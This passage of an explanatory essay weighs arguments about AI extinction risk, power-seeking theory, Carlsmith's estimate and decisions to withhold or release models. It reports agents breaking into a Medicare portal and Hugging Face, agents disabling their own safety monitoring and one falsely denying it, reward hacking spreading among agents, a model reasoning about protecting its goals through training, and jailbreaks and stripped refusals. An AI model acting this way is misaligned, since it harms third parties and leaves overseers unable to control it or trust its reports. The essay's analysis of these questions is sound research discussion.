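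| Who and when | Prediction | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander, 2022 | Larger models will stop making GPT-3's simple mistakes | Right about the trophies |
| Pinker, 2022 | They probably will not | Wrong about the trophies |
| Pinker, 2023 | AI is unlikely to improve exponentially | Wrong so far about software tasks |
| Pinker, 2023 | AI will probably always beat people at some tasks and not others | Right so far |
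| LeCun, 2023 | Language models like ChatGPT will disappear within five years | Due in June 2028, but they still lead the field |
| LeCun, 2023 | AI will not become superintelligent in one sudden event | Right so far |
| Patel's Skeptic | Developers will soon run out of good text | Partly right, but progress continued |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year, with extinction in 2030 in one ending | Not yet due |

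Pinker's prediction of uneven ability has held up well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

People who warn that AI could cause human extinction have made mistakes too. Alexander bet in 2022 that image generators would learn to follow complicated instructions within three years, and soon announced victory in a post called *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He later published another called *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Hinton's earlier error was to expect slower progress. LeCun told Griffiths that Hinton had expected human-level AI to take 50 or 100 years, and cut this to about 20 in the spring of 2023. Yudkowsky had long argued that an AI might go from roughly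 human ability to far greater ability in weeks or less. So far, models have improved over years, in steps that people could watch, although this does not rule out a sudden jump later.

The most important predictions from people who warn about AI are much harder to check. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, so one safe year is almost no evidence against it. Even if the estimate is correct, AI will probably not have killed everyone by 2036, and the estimate will then look wrong.

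### From ability to power

The results since 2022 refute the sceptics who thought that language models would soon stop improving or could never do original intellectual work. Those results leave open whether such ability would give a machine the power to overcome human resistance. Marcus, who has criticised language models for years, has moved to roughly this position. He writes that machines will "presumably" become superintelligent eventually, but he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligent machine, even one with a motive, would kill every human being. He thinks the people who warn of extinction know nothing about how war works.

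A model can prove a theorem with only a computer, but to defeat an army it would need weapons and factories, or people willing to work for it, and its opponents could try to cut off its electricity. Even Aaronson conceded that his sped-up geniuses would have limited ability to manipulate the physical world. According to Robbins, Pinker regards AI's dependence on people for chips and power as insurance against catastrophe.

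That insurance would protect people less if they gave control to AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told Griffiths that companies and armies led by humans would lose to those run by AI. Control could then pass to machines without a war. His argument assumes that competitors would keep delegating to AI even after they saw where it led, which has not been established. But it shows that Marcus is asking for more than the warning requires, because a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived.

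## Whether a powerful system would be dangerous by default

An AI system that could overpower humanity would be no threat if it only ever did what sensible people wanted. The extinction warners doubt that it would, and their central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train a model by rewarding its behaviour, which does not give it a goal that they have chosen or can check.
2. Almost any goal would give the system reasons to stay in operation and to gain resources.
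3. A much more capable system could act on those reasons even if people tried to stop it.
4. The first serious failure might be so bad that nobody gets a second try.

Someone who accepts all four premises should conclude that a powerful system is dangerous by default, meaning dangerous unless its developers find a way to make it safe. The argument leaves open whether they can. It does not require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone.

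### Drives without emotions

*The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Omohundro (2007), set out an early version of the argument that powerful AI would be dangerous by default. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design, even those with harmless goals, would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, defend themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

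Bostrom (2012), a philosopher then at Oxford, divided the idea into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would have the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell expressed the second thesis as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", a line that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats. A coffee-fetching robot would also have a reason to stop anyone from reprogramming it to fetch tea, because it would then fetch less coffee.

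*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes a more alarming example from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Minsky imagined a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment.

### What training puts into a model

ChatGPT's wordiness, which came from its raters' taste for long answers, was a harmless example of the difficulty with training.

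Thorstad (2026), a philosopher who rejects the larger argument, describes stranger cases in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Researchers rewarded a simulated agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The researchers had rewarded the wrong thing, but agents can also learn the wrong lesson from a sensible reward. An agent trained in a game where it had to open chests with keys collected the keys and ignored the chests when it played a version with plenty of keys.

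Russell imagines a similar mistake by a superintelligent system whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the medical trials.

Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best. It replied that it would not infect anyone, since its goal would be to save lives. He argues that a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is unlikely to take an instruction so literally, and that training in more varied situations makes it less likely to learn the wrong goal.

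Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and one of the most outspoken sceptics of 2023, accused people who warned of extinction of contradicting themselves. The usual form of this charge, which Pinker had also made, is that they imagine a machine smart enough to conquer the world but too stupid to understand what people meant. This is a fair criticism of Russell's cancer story and of the King Midas comparison mentioned in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat.

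But a system can understand exactly what people want and still pursue something else. Con artists, for example, usually understand their victims very well. GPT-4o's reply is good evidence that the model can explain why giving people cancer is wrong, but weaker evidence about what a more powerful agent would do after long training on tasks where only the score counts. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 experiment in which language models trained to maximise their score in games took the most power-seeking actions.

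To solve this problem, LeCun has since 2022 promoted a design in which engineers fix a system's objectives and safety limits in advance, and the system chooses actions that satisfy them. Developers would then know what the goal was, but they would still have to write objectives without disastrous loopholes like the one in Midas's wish. The leading models of 2026 do not use this design.

In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun said that developers can adjust existing language models not to give dangerous answers, the Korean news site inews24 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, the trouble with correcting a model this way is that gaining power often helps with the tasks developers reward. If developers penalise power-seeking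 only when they notice it, they may teach the model to seek power less noticeably.

### Whether a machine needs a wish to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that the wish to dominate evolved because human ancestors competed with one another to survive and reproduce, and that engineers have no need to build it into a machine. Pinker similarly argues that if intelligence is the ability to attain goals, more of it makes an agent better at attaining its goals but does not give it the goal of ruling over others.

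Bostrom could agree with all of this, since the orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from motive. He also claims that power is useful whatever the motive. A chess program will sacrifice most of its pieces to save its king, although evolution never gave it a fear of death. Hinton made the same point in September 2026, saying that an AI system might come to want people out of the way as a step towards some other goal, even if nobody was misusing it (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

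The evolutionary argument is still somewhat reassuring. Many people enjoy power for its own sake and want more than they can use. A machine without that desire would seek power only as far as its goal made the effort worthwhile, so a robot that fetches coffee would not seek much.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is optimistic for a different reason. In an interview with a Spanish newspaper, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she said she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives a reason to doubt this. If someone programs a system to lose at chess, greater intelligence will not make it start trying to win, even after it learns what people mean by "good". Mitchell could answer that language models,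 unlike chess programs, absorb human values along with human language. That may be true, but the reason for optimism would then be their training rather than their intelligence.

### A theorem about power

Turner and colleagues turned part of the argument into mathematics. They consider an agent that moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The agent is optimal, which means that it always follows the plan with the highest total reward. A number γ between 0 and 1 determines how much it values later rewards compared with immediate ones. They define the agent's power in a state s as:

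Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, with later rewards discounted. E is the average over many possible sets of rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. Power therefore measures how well the agent could do from its present position, averaged over the goals it might have.

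In a simplified version of their example, a robot has to choose between Off, which it can never leave, and a workshop with two states, A and B. In the workshop, it can stay where it is or move to the other state. Each of the three states has a random reward between 0 and 1.

- In Off, the robot receives the same reward for ever. A random number between 0 and 1 is 1/2 on average, so the robot's power is 1/2.
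- In A or B, the robot can settle in whichever state has the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so its power is 2/3.

If the robot maximizes only its long-run average reward, it will go to the best of the three states. Each is equally likely to be the best, so it chooses Off one time in three. If the workshop had 99 states, it would choose Off one time in 100.

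The theorem does not rely on random rewards. If the rewards are fixed at 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them to the three states. Off gets the 3 in two of these arrangements, and the workshop is the better choice in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If one set of final states contains a copy of another, the larger set is the better choice in at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so optimal agents tend to avoid it.

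Turner and colleagues note that their proof applies to optimal agents in finite environments, while trained systems are rarely optimal and can seldom observe everything that matters. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that rewards are not arbitrary, because designers usually try to choose good ones. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions.

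The theorem is in some tension with the premise about training. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, applies the theory to trained systems "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on. The agent that hoarded keys did not optimise that reward. One could instead apply the theorem to whatever goal the agent did acquire, but only if the agent has a definite goal and pursues it consistently.

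### How much power, and at whose expense

Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The theorem mainly supports the first claim, but the extinction warning depends on the third.

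He also objects to counting states. Suppose engineers replace Off with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. Dreamland has more states than the workshop, so by the same reasoning most optimal agents would go there, and developers would have an easy way to make them harmless. A clever agent would presumably notice that Dreamland's states are all much alike. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that Off is a single state.

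This is a serious problem for the theorem as a prediction, because the number of states depends partly on how somebody draws the diagram. Thorstad makes a similar criticism of rearranging the rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a man who prefers robbery, but this does not mean Thorstad was lucky to turn out as he did, since his upbringing and moral education made the other outcome unlikely. Training might make a bad outcome similarly unlikely for an AI system, but how reliably it does so is the same question raised by the premise about training.

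Tarsney (2025), another philosopher, defends part of the argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He agrees that instrumental convergence often predicts little when nothing is known about an agent's goals. One of his constructions can be worked out with four possible outcomes. The agent must choose between two kinds of power:

- A veto lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely.
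- A boost lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and likes the rest equally should take the veto, which rules that outcome out, while the boost would leave a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome, compared with 1/3 under the veto. Which option gives an agent more power therefore depends on its goal.

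The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It serves every goal at least as well as any alternative, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts more about an AI system with a good chance of taking control of everything than about one surrounded by strong rivals, for which trying to seize power would be risky and have other drawbacks.

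Tarsney adds that one agent can have power without taking it from another. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept anything the others suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. They come into conflict when they want different things and will not give way.

Thorstad's criticism is a good answer to anyone who thinks these arguments make catastrophe nearly certain. It is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to build such a system because, as Tarsney remarks, a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

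### Carlsmith's estimate

In April 2021, Carlsmith estimated the probability that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build systems that plan, understand power and surpass the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
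| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This continues until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith did not put much weight on the exact figure. With low and high estimates for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

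Companies now sell AI agents that make and carry out plans, and demand for them is enormous. If we treat Carlsmith's premises about feasibility and incentives as settled and keep his other figures, the result is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%.

Multiplying the probabilities of premises can mislead. If six premises each get a probability of 90%, the product is about 53%, so a person who finds every step very likely ends up only slightly above even odds. With ten such steps, the product would be 35%. People may hesitate to give any premise more than 90%, and an author could then lower the final figure just by splitting the argument into more steps. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

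People may also struggle to imagine properly that the earlier premises are true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power, safety would have proved harder than many people hoped, and earlier warnings would have failed to prevent the damage. Anyone in that world should be more pessimistic about what comes next. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false.

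Carlsmith discusses these problems himself. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he conceded that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He defends the method by arguing that some conclusions do depend on many things being true, and that an argument with few steps can hide this. He also mentions a bias in the opposite direction, because most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

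Carlsmith's estimate is more useful for locating disagreements than for its total. He gave the lowest probabilities, 40% each, to the premises that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones and that a very costly failure would grow into a permanent loss of control.

### Whether anything could count against the warning

Andreessen complained in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that people warning of extinction had no testable hypothesis. Researchers cannot safely test whether AI will cause human extinction, but they can test parts of the argument, such as whether trained models pursue goals their developers did not intend or interfere with attempts to control them.

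The complaint is stronger when it concerns good behaviour. Carlsmith suggests that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years, until openly seeking power became worth the risk. If misbehaviour supports the warning and good behaviour might be a pretence, no amount of good behaviour can refute the warning. People who warn of extinction should therefore say what would reassure them. A reliable way to read a model's goals from its weights might reassure them, but even current systems are still hard to interpret.

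In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disputes in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk, then compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. Of 9,182 pairs by different speakers, 82% contradicted each other. The speakers disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about the current state of the technology and regarded extinction as unacceptable, but disagreed about how quickly AI's abilities would grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

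### Whether there would be a second try

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin*, a June 2022 essay, that the developers of a system powerful enough to kill everyone must succeed on the "first critical try", because they could not learn from a failure as aircraft engineers learn from crashes. They can practise on weaker systems, but the behaviour of a system that cannot take control may not show what it would do if it could.

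Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In his view, such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more. That standard seems too strict. Aircraft software has bugs too, but other safeguards usually prevent them from killing passengers. Yampolskiy needs to show that one bug would be enough to defeat every safeguard.

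LeCun expects a long contest between attack and defence, as with earlier technologies. As Koçak and colleagues summarise his reasoning, breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody keeps a decisive advantage for long. He also expects that if an AI system tries to manipulate people, their own AI assistants will be at least as smart and will filter out its attempts like spam. This argument depends on the assistants acting in their users' interests, which is part of what those who warn of extinction doubt.

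A more general argument is that people will have checkpoints at which they can intervene. Swoboda and colleagues treat this as one of the three most popular arguments against existential risk. People have to decide to train a system, put it into use, connect it to other systems and give it money or equipment, and they could refuse at any point. If there were ten such checkpoints, and each had an independent 50% chance of stopping a dangerous system, only about one in a thousand would get past them all. But the checkpoints may not be independent. A system that deceives the people at one checkpoint may deceive the people at the next, and a company under competitive pressure may ignore several warnings in a row.

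Carlsmith partly agrees with the optimists. He expects quite a few smaller failures before a very large one, and thinks people would have strong reasons to respond. But he worries that the most cautious developers would fall behind while the least responsible carried on.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Some smaller failures have happened. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In June, one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July.

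Forlini (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents. He told her that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents entirely preventable.

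He is probably right that better containment would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but his account of the agents is less reassuring than he seems to think. An agent that breaks into another company's computers during an assigned task has adopted a harmful means to an ordinary end, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Hinton described current agents in similar terms, according to Ma: "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". The two men disagree mainly about whether engineers will be able to contain much more capable systems.

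The cases do not show how common such behaviour is, because 19 incidents could come from thousands of tasks or hundreds of millions. Breaking into a website to finish a task is also very different from seeking lasting control over people.

On 20 October, OpenAI described two further cases that bear more directly on control. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence in their tasks, but it had no explanation it found satisfactory. Over-persistence would involve no hidden plan, but that would not count against Omohundro's argument, which does not require one.

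Researchers can learn more from experiments, where they control the conditions. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, from November 2026, covers 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the striking results. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

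An innocent explanation is that the agents took the accepted cheat as a sign that the rules allowed it. This fits the first result well, but rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop agents from cheating, and they went on to cheat on new tasks. They may have been imitating what they saw. Cheating on a task is also not the same as seeking power. Vaid's results mainly support the premise about training, since they show that an agent that behaves well by itself may not keep doing so once it works with others.

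Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported a result closer to Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals. Its *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, from October 2026, found that the Chinese language model's written reasoning occasionally turned, without any prompting, to how its actions during training would affect later models. The model could have picked this up from the many online discussions of AI training, and it seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

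## Whether a model can be too dangerous to release

The argument from misuse is simpler than the argument about power-seeking because it doesn't assume that an AI system has goals of its own. Everyone with access to a general model can use its abilities, and some of them will want to defraud, sabotage or kill. If one in a million of ChatGPT's first 100 million users wanted to do something terrible, that would be 100 people. The danger they pose depends on what the model can help them do, and it is much greater if the model can help each of them attack thousands of computers.

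A company that runs a hosted service can close those 100 people's accounts, but it can't cut off their access to published weights. Opponents of secrecy usually reply that criminals could get the same help elsewhere, or that honest people gain more from the model than criminals do. These replies are stronger for some models than for others, and developers have had to judge them for very different models since 2019.

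### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion weights and had learned to predict text from 8 million web pages. On familiar subjects such as Brexit it produced a reasonable passage about half the time, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse. It published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

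OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it did not know whether it was the right one. It accepted that other researchers could reproduce the model, and mainly wanted to give people time to discuss the problem.

Critics disliked the publicity as much as the secrecy. The digital-rights group EFF thought OpenAI should not have hinted at dangers without backing them up, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. Others accused the company of generating hype. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discussed that accusation a month later, though its author, a former OpenAI intern, admitted to being "pretty shocked" by the quality of a GPT-2 story about unicorns. People also pointed out that Photoshop had made fakes possible for years. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered that fakes had never been so easy to make.

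OpenAI then released larger versions in stages while it looked for signs of harm. The February version had 124 million weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November.

Outside researchers studied the model in the meantime. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had first chosen the better GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. Another team showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for their cause.

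OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but such a detector can be unreliable when machine-written text is rare. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones, it would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones. More than four in five flags would be wrong. OpenAI thought a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

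OpenAI published the full model anyway. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and readers rated the full model's text barely more credible than text from the version already available (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72).

The fear of GPT-2 looks exaggerated now, though OpenAI conceded that it could not know about every threat and expected more misuse once text generators became more reliable. GPT-2 was a poor tool for anyone, including criminals, so its harmlessness is weak evidence that better models are safe. The delay in releasing it probably achieved little. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the delay could have kept such a model from others for only months.

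### Llama, 2023

A developer can release a model in steps only while it controls the weights. In 2022 Stability AI began by offering its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Meta, which had limited LLaMA to approved researchers to prevent misuse, lost control of the model's weights even sooner.

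In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company had assessed the risks. On 18 July Meta nonetheless published the weights of Llama 2 and allowed almost everyone to use them commercially, arguing that outside developers would help to find and fix faults. It did not release the training data, and it delayed one mid-sized version because it had not finished testing it for harmful behaviour.

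Meta had trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests. But in October, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, reported that it had removed the refusals from one version for less than $200. By comparison, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training the whole Llama 2 family would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Many of those who warned about open weights worried less about Llama 2 than about the precedent, because they thought that if Meta kept publishing its models, it would eventually publish a dangerous one.

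On 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit, supporters of openness replied with a joint statement organised by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. LeCun was among more than 70 initial signatories. They accepted that people could abuse open models but said the same of closed ones, and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They also feared that hasty regulation would concentrate power in a few companies.

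Kapoor and colleagues give a more detailed case for openness. Outsiders who have a model's weights can look for biases and security faults that its developer missed or chose not to disclose. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Scientists can repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly withdraw hosted models. When most software depends on one company's model, that company decides what the model may produce, and a single fault can affect all of that software. Kapoor and colleagues admit that some research requires the training data as well as the weights, and that open models will probably not weaken the few companies that dominate the market for specialised chips.

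No known catastrophe followed the release of Llama 2. But Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta's terms prohibited this, but Meta had no way to take the model back.

The clearest harm from open weights came from image generators, which people used to make vast numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent. Photoshop had already made such images possible, but Kapoor and colleagues found that the new models made them much easier for non-experts to produce. Many of the models run on an ordinary laptop, so it was too late to withdraw them.

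### Marginal risk

Judging a release requires estimating its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. Suppose swindlers defraud 1,000 people a year before a model is released and 1,020 a year afterward, and they use the model in 300 of the 1,020 frauds. The marginal harm is 20 frauds a year, because the other 280 would have happened anyway.

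Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing marginal risk. They worked through the example of automated searches for flaws in software, and in early 2024 their analysis ran roughly as follows:

1. Identify the threat. Individual hackers, small groups or states might use an open model to find flaws that they can exploit.
2. Establish the existing risk. Attackers already had automated tools, such as programs that feed software random input until it crashes. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
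3. Establish the existing defences. Defenders ran the same tools, protected their systems in several layers and paid rewards to people who reported flaws.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had automated the search with open models. They doubted that closed models were much safer, since a developer cannot easily tell an attacker's request from a defender's.
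5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders could add language models to their own tools, and they had better access to the systems they were protecting.
6. State the assumptions. Defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from disinformation to biological weapons, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies alone therefore could not show that open models had increased the risk, though this did not mean that the models were safe.

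The method has a weakness when the technology improves every few months, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each add 10% to the damage from cyberattacks, no single release looks alarming, but the damage ends up about 2.6 times as high. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also set aside scenarios in which AI takes control, so finding a low marginal risk of misuse does not address the fear of extinction.

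### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that cast doubt on the assumption about attack and defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

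Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, tested whether Mythos Preview and an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, could turn already repaired flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and have one by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The skill came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

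Anthropic, which had also held back an early version of Claude in 2022, decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. It published a 244-page report on the model, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes, but gave access only to 11 partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

Its reasoning depended on timing. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, because they can find and repair flaws before they publish their code. In the short run attackers could gain more, because repairs take time and people have to install them. When Anthropic made its announcement, maintainers had fully repaired less than 1% of the flaws the model had found.

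OpenAI was also restricting access to some of its models. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a summary of a TIME article from 24 April, gives Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind as examples of restricted access amid concern about misuse in biology and cybersecurity. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also planning to release a security model in phases, starting with a small group of partners.

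Nolan also reported the main technical criticism. The security firm AISLE had found that models anyone can download could detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had advertised. If so, withholding Mythos did less good than Anthropic hoped. But AISLE had given those models the sections of code that contained the flaws, which made the task much easier than searching whole programs unaided, as Mythos had done. Some open-source developers objected for a different reason. They thought the world would be safer if every defender had the model, not just those Anthropic had chosen.

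By 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking and repairing the flaws had become harder than finding them. Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so even by its own estimate it was giving defenders only a head start.

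### The guarded release of Claude Fable

On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Separate AI systems (classifiers) monitor users' requests, and a weaker model answers when they detect one about hacking, as well as most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers who were offered rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, although Britain's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one. Selected defenders got the same model with fewer restrictions, under the name Mythos 5.

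Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards.

Anthropic defended itself with an argument about marginal risk. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen the Amazon report, agreed that the government had overreacted. Critics had used much the same argument in April against withholding Mythos. The argument was stronger in June because it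 concerned only what one trick had unlocked, and weaker models could apparently do all of that.

The government lifted its controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic still offers two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. Whether the model is too dangerous to release therefore depends on who is using it and with which safeguards. A developer that publishes weights cannot make this distinction, because users can run the model without the developer's classifiers.

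### Whether the evidence is still thin

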